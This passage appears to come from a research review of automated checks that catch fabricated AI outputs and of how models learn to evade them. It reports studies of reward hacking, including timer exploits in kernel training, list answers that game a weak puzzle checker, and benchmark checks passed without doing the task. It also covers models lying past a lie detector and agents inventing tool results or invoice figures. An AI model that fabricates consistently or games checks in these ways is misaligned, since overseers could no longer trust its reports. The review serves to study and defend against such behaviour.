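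- the table's shape, such as its number of rows and columns
- patterns in the numbers, such as repeated values, sorted columns, and values that equal the difference between two others.

They trained a classifier on these features and set its threshold to flag about 5% of human papers. They then tested it on new GPT-4o papers and on papers by GPT-5.2, a later model whose papers weren't in the training data.

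| Model that wrote the papers | Fabricated papers flagged | Human papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.8% | 5.4% |

The classifier had learned patterns in GPT-4o's output, so the fall does not necessarily mean that GPT-5.2's numbers were more realistic. But anyone who screens papers faces the same problem whenever a new model comes out, and GPT-5.2 is no longer current.

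None of these features is impossible. The test of how well numbers fit together checks whether a row contains three values where one is the difference between the other two. Human tables scored 0.50 on average and GPT-4o's scored 0.24. A row with three unrelated measurements scores zero even if every value is correct, so a low score may mean only that the table doesn't list any differences. The result is therefore weak evidence that models subtract wrongly.

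The shape of the tables alone was enough to find 85.1% of the GPT-4o papers, with 4.9% false alarms. Much of the detector's success may thus come from GPT-4o's tendency to produce certain layouts, which is unrelated to whether the numbers are true.

The false-alarm rate may not hold for other papers either. Huang and colleagues ran the detector on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It flagged 17 (1.2%), whereas a false-alarm rate of 5% would have produced about 73 flags even if every paper was genuine. Nobody knows whether any of the 17 was fabricated, and Huang and colleagues say the flags are only a way to decide which papers to review first.

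If 20 of 1,000 submitted papers were fabricated with GPT-5.2, only about one flag in 13 would be correct at the measured rates.

Researchers can look for similar warning signs in raw data. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026) compares seven real surveys with survey data generated by 15 models, using five types of statistical pattern. This comparison can expose fabricated data that break no rule, but it requires a similar real survey.

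### Rule-based checks in finance, medicine and data extraction

Several groups have tested fixed rules on documents with known errors. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) made 1,942 copies of financial statements from 43 large US companies, changing one number in each copy by about 0.5% to 20% or more. A program then applied 15 accounting rules, such as "assets equal liabilities plus equity".

In *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, Lu, Zheng and Han (2026) created ten sets of tables for simulated cancer trials and planted 15 errors in each set, all of types that their program checks. One version of the tables used the row and column labels that the program was designed for, and another worded them differently.

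Zhou and Snyder's system in *TableVision* (2026) reads scanned election returns from old US government registers and accepts a column only if the extracted votes add up exactly to the printed total. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a check on 322 invalid tool calls that ten language models produced.

| Test | Coverage | Errors caught | False alarms |
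|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: 15 accounting rules (Panda) | about 53% | 52.8% | 0 of 43 unaltered statements |
| Medicine: expected labels (Lu and colleagues) | 100% by design | 100% | none |
| Medicine: reworded labels, matched without a language model (Lu and colleagues) | reduced by unrecognised labels | 53–59% | just over 1% of flags |
| Medicine: reworded labels, matched by a language model (Lu and colleagues) | nearly 100% | 99.3% | none |
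| Data extraction: column totals on clean pages (Zhou and Snyder) | 20 of 30 columns | 4 of 4 wrong columns | 0 of 16 correct columns |
| Agents: invalid tool calls (*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*) | 100% by design | 322 of 322 | – |

In the finance test, the program caught every changed number that appeared in one of the 15 rules, regardless of the size of the change, and missed all the others. It therefore caught every error in figures that must match between two statements, but only 31% of errors in sums within a statement and 14.2% of errors in comparisons between years.

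When Panda extended the list to 30 rules, the program caught every error but also flagged every unaltered statement. One of the new rules required capital expenditure to equal all cash spent on investing, which is false for any company that also buys other businesses. The original rules produced no false alarms partly because Panda had excluded companies whose data broke the basic accounting rules and filled in some missing values so the totals matched.

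Language models given a checklist of accounting relationships also raised many false alarms. In nine of 14 complete runs, the model flagged 95% to 100% of the unaltered statements. Many of these models are now old.

In the medical test, the arithmetic worked whenever the program recognised what a row meant. When labels were reworded, the program often failed to recognise them and so didn't apply the rule. Using ChatGPT to match the labels, while leaving the calculations to the program, fixed nearly all of these failures. Seven biostatisticians, who each had up to about an hour to review one set of tables, found 47% of the errors on average, and 53% of their flags were correct.

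The election tables show that the reliability of a pass can vary greatly, even for a single check. Zhou and Snyder compared 934 of the totals that their system had accepted in Wisconsin registers with official returns, and 933 were correct. But when they applied the same check to the output of ordinary text-recognition programs on badly scanned pages, it accepted 23 columns, all of them wrong. Those programs had not read any column correctly, so a column could pass only if its wrong numbers happened to add up.

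Columns often failed the sum check because the printed source was wrong. Of 2,201 columns from the Wisconsin registers, 159 still did not add up after rereading. Two readers confirmed that the system had copied 118 of these correctly and that the printed figures were inconsistent. Rejecting every column that failed would have discarded those accurate copies.

### Fabrications by the models themselves

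Planted errors are easier to catch than many fabrications, because whoever plants an error changes only one number, while a model may change several so that they agree. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026) reports that models reading receipts and invoices, particularly Gemini 3 Pro, sometimes altered the price of an item or invented a tax line so that the items matched the total. These fabrications make the record pass a sum check. Gemini also often made up a plausible invoice number when the document had none.

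Studies of real extraction tasks often report how many checks failed, which is different from a catch rate. In *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025), Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract tables from about 1,050 pages of budget documents from the Indian state of Karnataka. The results passed 1,952 of 2,311 checks (84%). The researchers had no correct version for comparison, so nobody can tell how many of the figures that passed were wrong, or how many failures came from errors in the documents themselves.

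The pass rate and the accuracy together still don't show how many errors the checks catch. In *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025), a program extracted 94% of fields correctly and passed 93% of consistency checks. These figures don't show whether the wrong fields were in the invoices that failed, so the checks could have caught most of the errors or very few.

Logs make some fabrications by agents easy to count. Gurram examined 13 models, most of them now old, in a simulated environment with calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, agents reported tool results without having run any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs. The main cause was the test software, which let a model write a tool request and a final answer together and then ended the run without carrying out the request. In a sample of 100 runs, a majority of three annotators, who did not check the tools' own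 records, accepted eight answers that described plausible results when the agent had not run a tool.

There is less evidence in medicine. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) measured how well a program with six types of check found errors when one was missing. The program found 65.6% of errors without the numerical check and 74.0% without the date and time check, so the numerical check contributed more. Many of the other checks, such as those for negation and implication, depend on interpreting language.

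Other medical projects use date rules as a safeguard without measuring what they catch. In *Automated abstraction of clinical parameters of multiple myeloma from real-world clinical notes*, the system replaced impossible dates and dates outside the study period with the date of the clinical note, which is always possible but may still be wrong. *From Manual Search to Artificial Intelligence* describes a project that could not independently test its extraction program, so it judged the program by whether the resulting patient histories were clinically plausible, a test that invented histories can also pass.

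Nobody appears to have measured the full catch rate of these rules on fabrications that models produce in ordinary financial, medical or extraction work. The figures above come from planted errors, misread scans and tests designed to provoke invalid tool calls. False-alarm rates on ordinary documents are also mostly unknown.

Developers could measure part of this by giving a system blank scans, as in the clinic example. Every value it returns is fabricated, so the share of those records that the rules flag is a true catch rate that already accounts for coverage. The rate might differ for partly legible documents, because the model could make its fabricated values consistent with the real ones.

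## Whether models learn to pass the checks

A catch rate describes the fabrications a model produces now, and it can fall once failing the check has consequences. A model under pressure to pass can stop fabricating, admit that it has no answer, or keep fabricating but make the invented values consistent.

Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 outputs are fabricated and that the checks flag 30 of them. The developer starts penalising failures, and the next 1,000 outputs produce only 3 flags. Any of the three responses could explain the fall (the figures are invented):

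| Outcome | Fabricated outputs | Flags | Fabricated share of the answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pressure | 100 | 30 | 7.2% |
| The model fabricates less | 10 | 3 | 0.7% |
| The model abstains 90 times instead of fabricating | 10 | 3 | 0.8% |
| The model fabricates consistently | 100 | 3 | 9.7% |

Only consistent fabrication is evasion, and a model can do it without intending to deceive. It leaves users worse off than before, because nearly all the fabrications now pass the checks. The number of flags can't distinguish honesty from evasion, since both produce 3 flags. Abstentions are easy to count, though a model may also abstain on questions it could have answered.

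*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that collecting more results from the same check doesn't help detect fabrications that pass it. The proof assumes that the check accepts every correct output, as an impossibility check should. It compares a world in which every passing output is true with one in which some are fabricated. The check gives the same verdicts in both, so the full record of outputs and verdicts is also the same, and any alarm based on that record would go off equally often in both. A reader who knows the subject might do better, but only by using information from outside the record.

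### Ability and instructions

A model can get better at passing the checks without being trained to pass them. As its arithmetic improves, its honest reports become more accurate and its invented ones more consistent, so both contain fewer impossible claims. Detectors based on warning signs can also weaken with each new model. Huang and colleagues trained one on tables from GPT-4o, and it missed most of those from GPT-5.2. Nobody appears to have measured how the pass rate of fabricated outputs changes from one generation of models to the next.

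Instructions can have a faster effect. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for three fictional studies of eye treatments. Of 304 forensic tests on the datasets, 103 (33.9%) found signs of fabrication. They then built a custom version of GPT-4o with instructions that described the faults, and had it make 12 more datasets. Only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) found such signs, and four datasets passed as authentic.

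All 24 datasets were fabricated by design, so the improvement can't have come from honesty or abstention. However, most of the faults that Taloni and colleagues list in the first 12 datasets were not impossible:

| Fault | Number found | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly calculated age | 9 | Impossible |
| Patient's name doesn't match the stated gender | 12 | Warning sign |
| First visit on a weekend | 12 | Warning sign |
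| Very weak correlations between variables | 12 | Warning sign |
| Repetitive patterns in the last digits | 7 | Warning sign |
| Suspicious distribution of values | 6 | Warning sign |
| Values not spread evenly | 4 | Warning sign |

The experiment is therefore better evidence about warning signs than about impossibilities. But an age is easier to correct than a distribution, because the model only has to subtract one date from another. Current models are also much better at calculation than GPT-4o.

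A developer can give similar help by accident. A prompt that tells a model to make sure the groups add up to the total reveals the constraint, and so does an error message. If a system replies that a mean of 5.19 is impossible for 28 people, the model may go back to the source and find the right figure, or it may just change 5.19 to 5.18.

### Retrying until an output passes

Many systems ask the model to try again when an output fails. If an invented value passes with probability p and the model invents a new one each time, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

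1 − (1 − p)^n.

An invented mean for 28 people has a 28% chance of passing GRIM. Five independent attempts all fail with probability 0.72^5, or about 19%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 81%.

| Invented value | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean for 28 people | 28.0% | 80.7% | 99.9% |
| Weekday | 14.3% | 53.7% | 95.4% |
| Decimal check digit | 10.0% | 41.0% | 87.8% |
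| Three means for 28 people each | 2.2% | 10.5% | 35.8% |

Allowing five attempts thus cuts the check's catch rate on these means from 72% to 19%. The rate falls less if the model repeats the same wrong value each time, and more if the error message shows how to calculate a value that passes.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) shows how quickly this can happen, using deliberately faulty checkers. One checker for tool calls tested only whether the required fields were present, and accepted 87% of the wrong calls. In 98 of 100 trials, an automatic search that submitted one call after another needed at most two tries to find a wrong call that passed. The formula gives almost the same result for two independent attempts that each have an 87% chance of passing.

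Retrying also produces true answers, but more attempts don't increase their share of the outputs that pass. Suppose that on a hard task a model gives a true answer in 20% of attempts and an invented one in 80%, and that 28% of the invented answers pass. Each attempt then has a 20% chance of a true pass and a 22.4% chance of a false one. The first output to pass has a 53% chance of being invented, whether it comes on the second attempt or the fiftieth. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites 2024 work by Stroebl and colleagues that found a similar limit for code, which no amount of computing power can raise.

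Constrained decoding, which masks every token that would break a schema, has the same effect in a single attempt. In both cases, the final output doesn't show that the model nearly failed. A system that retries should therefore keep the failed attempts, because they are still evidence about the answer that eventually passed.

### Checks in the training reward

Reinforcement learning puts the strongest pressure on models to pass the checks. The model generates outputs, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score depends on a check, a fabrication consistent enough to pass gets the same reward as an honest output.

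The size of the reward determines whether abstaining is worthwhile. Suppose a passing output earns 1 point, while a failure or an abstention earns nothing. An invented mean for 28 people then earns 0.28 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that models may take shortcuts on science benchmarks for this reason, since guessing always beats giving up when only the final answer counts.

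A penalty of c points for failing lowers the fabricator's average score to 0.28 − 0.72c, so abstaining scores higher once c exceeds 0.39. But a model that invents a total and calculates the mean from it always passes, so it always gets the full point and the penalty never applies, however large it is. The developer could also give a full point for abstaining, but then the model would score no higher by answering questions honestly than by abstaining.

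Moya and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a small language model. The model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed. After training, 99.4% of the model's answers passed, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment made the shortcut easy to learn because the hint was in every prompt and the model had seen examples of copied answers beforehand.

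In simpler simulations, the result depended on how common the false answers were at the start. When they made up 10% of accepted answers, training increased correctness. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell throughout training.

Larger models have learned shortcuts too. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for the rule that separated the eastbound ones, such as "trains with a red car go east". A weak checker tested only whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains passed. Models from the GPT-5 family sometimes gave such a list, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 never did. GPT-5-mini gave one 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high.

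To test whether training was the cause, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one model. The copy trained with the weak checker increasingly gave lists instead of rules. The other copy hardly used this shortcut. Its checker renamed the trains before testing the answer, which made a list useless. All these results come from one kind of puzzle.

Training on a check can also have almost no effect. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), a model had to state whether an access system would allow a request and cite the features that decided it. One scorer checked only whether the stated decision was right. The training method relies on differences between the scores of several outputs, and nearly every output passed, so the model learned nothing from 137 of 150 steps. An impossibility check that almost every output passes would probably do little to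 train a model either to be honest or to evade the check.

A different scorer in the same study rewarded the model for citing enough features but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model began to cite more features than it needed, in one case eight when three were enough. Its score reached 0.940, while the true quality of its explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict such failures before training by measuring how often a scorer gave the worse of two explanations the higher score. The scorer that ignored irrelevant features made this error 21% of the time.

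Zhang found no learned evasion in three small coding models. Some copies of the models earned rewards for passing a weak set of tests, and others for passing a more thorough set. In the main model, about 48% of the rewarded programs that passed the weak tests but failed the thorough ones were actually wrong. But the share of false passes didn't grow over 400 training steps, and the same wrong programs had already appeared before training. On new tasks, the two groups ended 0.2 percentage points apart. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short, so the result may not hold for larger models or longer training.

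### Training on kernel speed

Developers who train models to write fast GPU kernels have repeatedly met these problems. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for how much faster its kernels ran than PyTorch's. In early training, 82 of the 250 programs it produced (32.8%) exploited a fault in the timer, which measured only part of the work. This produced an apparent 18-fold speedup. Other programs made the task smaller or reused stored results.

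Instructions in the prompt were not enough to stop this, so Li and colleagues corrected the timer. They also limited unusually high rewards and had a second model inspect any sudden jump in the score. That model identified cheating a little over 60% of the time. The final system had a median speedup of 1.42 times and an average of 3.12 times.

These were measurement faults, and the reward did not include an impossibility check. A hardware bound like the one in SOL-ExecBench might have caught some of the false times. But if the reward included the bound, a model that could manipulate the timer would earn the most by reporting times just above it.

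*DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer parallel to a format check. AutoTriton, an earlier model, got no reward in training for code without the tag that marks a custom kernel. It sometimes wrote programs that included a tagged kernel but never ran it. On one set of KernelBench tasks, the released model still cheated in about 10% of its programs.

Liu and colleagues instead recorded which kernels actually ran and rejected any program that ran none. This check kept their own model improving past about 50 training steps, where it had otherwise stopped, but many of its programs moved only a trivial part of the task into a custom kernel and left the rest to PyTorch. In one case the kernel accounted for 0.014% of the running time. Liu and colleagues then added a reward for the kernel's share of the running time and filtered out most training examples where that share was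 small. Many more of the model's programs then ran at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch's.

### Training against a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied the choice between honesty and evasion directly, using about 65,000 conversations in which the model had information it could report or deny. In one, an app's log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

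The lie detector was a classifier trained on a model's internal activity. In the training data, an undetected lie scored 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie scores an average of 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points. Lying should therefore score less on average than telling the truth once the detector catches more than a third of lies.

In fact, discouraging lies required a much better detector. When models generated their own answers during training, they lied in over 85% of responses if the detector's hit rate was below roughly 70%. One model lied in 93% of its responses with a hit rate of 57%, while another lied in 8% with a hit rate of 95%. The average hit rate is misleading because a model gets direct feedback on its attempts and can learn to tell the lies that the detector misses.

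A strong penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour also kept it honest, even with a hit rate of about 70%. Models that learned from fixed pairs of answers, and so couldn't try out new lies, had deception rates below 25% at realistic hit rates. Cundy and Gleave used models with up to 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size.

Cundy and Gleave's detector is an imperfect comparison for impossibility checks, because it read the model's internal activity and could be applied to every response. Panda's accounting rules caught 53% of errors. At that rate, training with the detector would have produced mostly deceptive models. The exact detection rate needed to prevent this would differ with other rewards and data.

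### Finding and repairing weak checks

Models can find a way past many existing checks without any special training. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 command-line tasks for AI agents, taken from five sets. They told three models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to pass each task's check without doing the task. The models couldn't see the checking code, but they succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). Models may cheat on a much smaller share of tasks when no one asks them to.

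Zhong and colleagues then repaired some of the checks automatically, in a loop:

1. One model tries to pass the check without doing the task.
2. A second model changes the check to reject that attempt.
3. A third model attempts the task honestly. The system keeps the change only if this attempt passes.

The loop used a relatively weak model, Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows the results of a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, against the original and repaired checks.

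| Attempts that passed | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits that people had already published | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| The stronger model's own exploits | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest solutions | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench figures come from a single task, though all the tasks in that group share the same checking code. Zhong and colleagues had also replaced the third model with a fixed reference solution for KernelBench to save time, so the loop's final check rejected every honest solution until they had a model loosen it. On Terminal Bench, a group of 77 command-line tasks, the repaired checks still rejected some honest solutions. One check rejected solutions that used a legitimate variant of a statistical method.

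Some checks can't be repaired because honest and dishonest work leave the same traces. In one task, the agent has to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the test environment, the result looks the same as if the agent had only deleted it.

Adding one check is sometimes enough to stop models from fooling a judge. In training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, the agents learned to confuse the language model that judged part of their work. A check on the style of their answers stopped this.

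### Keeping some checks out of training

A developer can keep some checks out of training and use them only to measure the trained model. If the pass rate rises on the training checks but not on the held-out ones, the model has probably learned to pass those checks without becoming more honest.

Suppose the training reward includes GRIM but not GRIMMER, the test for standard deviations. A model that has learned only to choose possible means will still invent standard deviations, and in the 28-person example about 64% of those would fail GRIMMER. But a model that calculates both figures from an invented list of answers will pass both tests. The held-out check should therefore use evidence that the training checks don't use, such as a tool log.

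Researchers have tested this approach with graders, though apparently not with impossibility checks on fabricated facts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a panel of reference graders that took no part in training. Even with the better of two training graders, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of the criteria that the training grader had newly credited a medical model with meeting. For a science model, it rejected 19% to 28%.

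Cundy and Gleave also recommend held-out monitoring. A held-out check loses some of its value each time a developer uses it to choose between versions of a model, because that choice also favours versions that pass it.

### Making consistent invention expensive

Another reply is to add constraints that interact, so that inventing a consistent report takes more effort than doing the work. If the summary of the drug trial had to include every patient's visits, doses and headaches, an honest author could copy them from the records, but a fabricator would have to make every total, average and date agree.

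If a check involves only numbers, a model that can write code needs little extra effort to fabricate ones that pass. Fabrication is harder when a check involves a record that the model can't write. For example, if an agent's log must show a test run after the last edit, the easiest way to pass is usually to run the tests.

The kernel experiments support this idea. Requiring the kernel to run, and then rewarding its share of the running time, brought the easiest passing program closer to the intended work. Ray also tested adding rules one at a time. Checking only for required fields let through 87% of wrong tool calls. Also checking the tool's name reduced this to 75%, checking the values to 37%, and three further rules to zero. Ray had planted only the faults that these rules cover, so a model could still find others. Nobody appears to have measured whether interacting constraints make fabrication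 take more effort than honest work in ordinary reports.

### Auditing a sample

Looking up a passing answer can show whether it is fabricated, which the check cannot do. In the example at the start of this section, 0.7% of the passing answers were fabricated if the model had become honest and 9.7% if it had learned to evade the checks. An auditor who looked up 50 passing answers at random would expect to find about 0.35 fabrications in the first case and 4.9 in the second. If the model had learned to evade the checks, the chance of finding none would be about 0.6%.

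Moya and colleagues also used audits during training. They told the training program whether some or all of the accepted answers were correct, and the program made the wrong ones less likely without slowing the rise in the pass rate. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the model's final answers were correct. When they audited a random quarter, 95.2% were correct, compared with 2.2% without audits.

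This is the most direct test of the three replies, but it used a model with half a billion parameters, one artificial task and audits that were always right. A real audit can miss fabrications, and for unpublished work the auditor may have to inspect the raw data or repeat part of the work.

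## Where the checks sit in automated oversight

Audits can find fabrications that pass every impossibility check, but a reviewer who spends several minutes on each output can audit only a small share of them. An oversight system can therefore work in stages:

1. A program applies fixed rules to every output.
2. A language model judges some of the outputs that pass.
3. People or lookups check a few, mainly those that the judge flagged and a random sample of the rest.

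### What each stage contributes

Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs, and 5,000 of them are fabrications (all figures here are invented). Rules that catch 20% of fabrications find 1,000. Reviewers then check a random sample of 5,000 from the remaining 99,000 outputs. That sample contains about 202 fabrications, and reviewers who detect 80% of them find about 162.

Reviewers are four times as likely as the rules to recognise a fabrication, but the rules check every output. Without the rules, people would have to review 25,000 randomly chosen outputs to find 1,000 fabrications. Even if the rules caught only 4% of fabrications, they would find 200, the same number people would find by reviewing 5,000 random outputs.

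The rules save the later stages little work, because 99,000 outputs remain. They can add work if they raise false alarms. If they also flagged 1% of the 95,000 true outputs, reviewers would have to sort through 1,950 flags, 950 of them false.

We can now add a model judge that examines a random 20,000 of the remaining outputs and flags 60% of the fabrications and 5% of the true outputs. It raises about 1,445 flags, of which 485 are correct. The reviewers check all the flagged outputs and use their other 3,555 reviews on a random sample of the unflagged ones.

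| Stage | Outputs examined | Fabrications found |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Model judge, with reviewers checking its flags | 20,000 | 388 |
| Random review | 3,555 | 102 |

The same 5,000 reviews now find 490 fabrications instead of 162, because a third of the outputs the judge flags are fabrications. But about 3,500 of the original 5,000 still get through.

A simple early check saves more work when it can settle a claim conclusively. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, built a system that tests each chemical claim with the least demanding method able to decide it. Checks on notation settled 40.9% of the checkable claims, database searches for a compound's identity settled 48.7%, and tables of known properties settled the other 10.4%. No claim needed the most demanding method, a quantum-mechanical calculation.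 An impossibility check can't settle a claim that passes it, so most outputs still need the later stages.

The best order for the stages depends on the resources each one uses. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* describes a pipeline in which a language model reviews each program first, so that the GPU doesn't run unpromising ones.

### What to do after a failure

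When an output fails a check, the system can block it, return it to the model for correction, escalate it to a person, or record the failure and release it.

| Response | Advantage | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Block | No reader relies on the output | A false alarm costs the user a true output |
| Return for correction | The model may fix an honest mistake | The error message reveals the rule |
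| Escalate | A person can look for the cause | False alarms use up reviewers' time |
| Record and release | Developers can measure a new rule before enforcing it | Readers may rely on a false output |

A system can also combine these responses. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) proposes a design for railway signalling data in which a language model suggests a change and a program tests it against formal rules, such as the minimum distance between track beacons. An engineer confirms the change, and a log records every suggestion with its verdict.

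Some systems act on single claims instead of whole outputs. *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (2026) describes a system that uses a company's documents to answer questions. If it can't trace a claim to any passage, it can remove the claim silently, label it "not verified" or send it to a person. After a silent removal, the reader doesn't know that the model made an unsupported claim, which might be a reason to distrust the rest of the answer.

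Returning an output to the model for correction works best when the model can find the right answer in its input. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model converts written policies into code. If a policy lets patients see "their own records" but the code doesn't check who owns a record, a program sends the model a message naming the missing condition. The message reveals what the program checks for, but the model could already find that condition in the policy.

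Polat and colleagues give a formula for what correction achieves. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong at first, d the share of wrong answers that the checker flags, and r the share of those that the model then corrects. Let f be the share of correct answers that the checker flags by mistake, and h the share of those that the model then makes wrong. The share of wrong answers after correction is

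e(1 − dr) + (1 − e)fh.

For molecular formulas, 22% of answers were wrong at first, the checker flagged 82% of those, and the model corrected 97% of the flagged ones. Without counting false alarms, the expected final error rate is 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or 4.5%. The measured rate was 4%.

The correction rate was high because the checker gave the model the right formula from a database. In another test, the system flagged answers based only on disagreement between repeated samples. It had no correct value to supply, and only 46% of the regenerated answers were correct. An impossibility check doesn't supply the right answer either. With a correction rate of 46%, the error rate for molecular formulas would have fallen only to 13.7%, and some of the remaining errors might then have passed the check.

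The second term of the formula matters most for models that are usually right. On a set of physical constants, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 answered everything correctly before the checker intervened. Their scores then fell to 97.1% and 94.3% because false alarms led them to change correct answers.

### HIVE's post-checks

A program can also repair a failed output without consulting the model. Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *HIVE*, did this while preparing data to train a hallucination detector. They had a small language model compare answers with the known correct ones and produce a record for each. The record contained a label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect or unverifiable), an error type and the exact words that looked suspect. A program then checked and repaired the record:

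- If the final label was 1, it set the error type to "none" and cleared the suspect words.
- If the final label was 0, it cleaned up any suspect words that did not appear in the answer.
- If it could not read the record, it assigned the label 0, with the error type "incomplete" if correct answers were available and "unsupported" if not.

The program could also change the label if it conflicted with the known answers.

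Suppose the judge labels an answer 1 but gives the error type "factual_error" and quotes "1955" as suspect. The fields contradict each other, so at least one is wrong. If the label stays at 1, the program erases the error type and the quotation, so the final fields show no sign of the contradiction. The default label, 0, is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the answer was wrong or that the judge's record was unreadable.

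The default is reasonable for training data, since it stops unreadable records from counting as correct answers. Zhao and colleagues also kept a parsed copy of the judge's output beside the final fields. A system that saved only the repaired fields would lose evidence of how often its judge contradicts itself.

Two people later labelled 120 of the answers. The automatic labels matched their agreed verdict on correctness 92.5% of the time and on error type 78.3% of the time. The comparison used only the repaired records, so it doesn't show whether the repairs improved accuracy.

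### Where rules come from

Experts wrote most of the rules described so far, usually starting from a reason why no true output could break them. Developers can also derive rules from past failures or have a model propose them. These rules need more testing, because a pattern in past failures may also occur in true outputs.

Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SPADE*, found a source of rules in the edits that developers make to their prompts. A developer who adds "not exceeding 100 words" has probably seen the model write too much. SPADE turns such edits into rules in four steps:

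1. GPT-4 reads each edit and lists the requirements it implies.
2. GPT-4 writes a short program to test each requirement.
3. The system runs these programs on sample outputs that people have marked as good or bad.
4. An optimiser chooses a small set of programs that catches enough bad outputs without flagging too many good ones.

Many of the programs are not impossibility checks, since they test style or query another model. But any large set of rules needs the last step, because false alarms accumulate. When Shankar and colleagues used every proposed program, the programs flagged all the good outputs along with the bad ones. Some programs had bugs, and others required wording that no output contained.

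Testing the programs one at a time didn't prevent them from flagging too many good outputs when used together. For a service that suggests outfits, 67 programs each flagged no more than 25% of the good outputs, but together they flagged 88%. Even if 67 independent rules each flag only 3% of good outputs, together they flag 1 − 0.97^67, or 87%.

SPADE reduced the set to 40 programs, which flagged 22% of the good outputs. The share of bad outputs they caught also fell, from 97% to 62%. A false-alarm rate of 22% is far too high for automatic rejection, because in the example with 100,000 outputs, about 21,000 true ones would be rejected.

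The samples were also too small to show that a rule is safe. The outfit service had 48 good outputs, and a rule that flags 6% of good outputs has about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 48. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 good outputs with no flags.

A proposed rule may not test what its name suggests. When prompts told a model to avoid unrelated ideas, GPT-4 wrote programs that searched the answers for phrases such as "unrelated". Reading the code would reveal this, but testing it on a small sample might not.

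In *PROMPTEVALS*, Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025) collected 2,087 prompts from developers, with 12,623 criteria for judging the outputs, and tested how well models could generate relevant criteria. *RuleForge* (2026) describes a system that writes rules for detecting attacks on websites. Before a rule goes into use, a model judge estimates whether it would miss attacks or flag harmless traffic. On 100 generated rules, the judge's scores ranked a good rule above a bad one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores help in choosing which rules to test first, but they are too weak to replace the tests.

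### Keeping rules up to date

Rules that depend on stored facts can become wrong when the facts change. Polat and colleagues traced the false alarms on physical constants to a reference value based on an outdated convention. Correcting the reference values stopped the harm to the two models.

A similar problem affected their check on band gaps, which determine how well materials conduct electricity. The models gave measured values, but the database held calculated ones, which are typically lower. Of the 116 answers the checker flagged, 107 were correct. This check was a lookup, but impossibility checks that use stored figures carry the same risk.

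Developers can look for faults in a checker by running it on cases with known answers. The Stanford lab's pipeline regularly tests its verifiers on programs known to be correct, broken or deceptive. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of tasks for AI agents that operate desktop software, instead looked for cases where its coded checkers disagreed with a reference evaluation. It found 159 disagreements on 450 simple tasks. The checker was at fault in 76 of these, and an automatic procedure repaired 68. On a separate set of 120 tasks, the checkers' agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

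### KernelGuard

*KernelBot* is an online platform that hosts contests for writing fast GPU programs. Some entrants use AI agents, and some submissions cheated, for example by manipulating the timer or reporting physically impossible speeds. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, describe a defence with three parts:

- rules, initially supplied by experts, that search the code for known tricks
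- minimum running times, set conservatively, that no honest program could beat
- a language model that investigates submissions for signs of cheating.

When the model flags a trick with high confidence, the finding becomes a new rule. Checking each later submission against that rule takes much less work than the original investigation.

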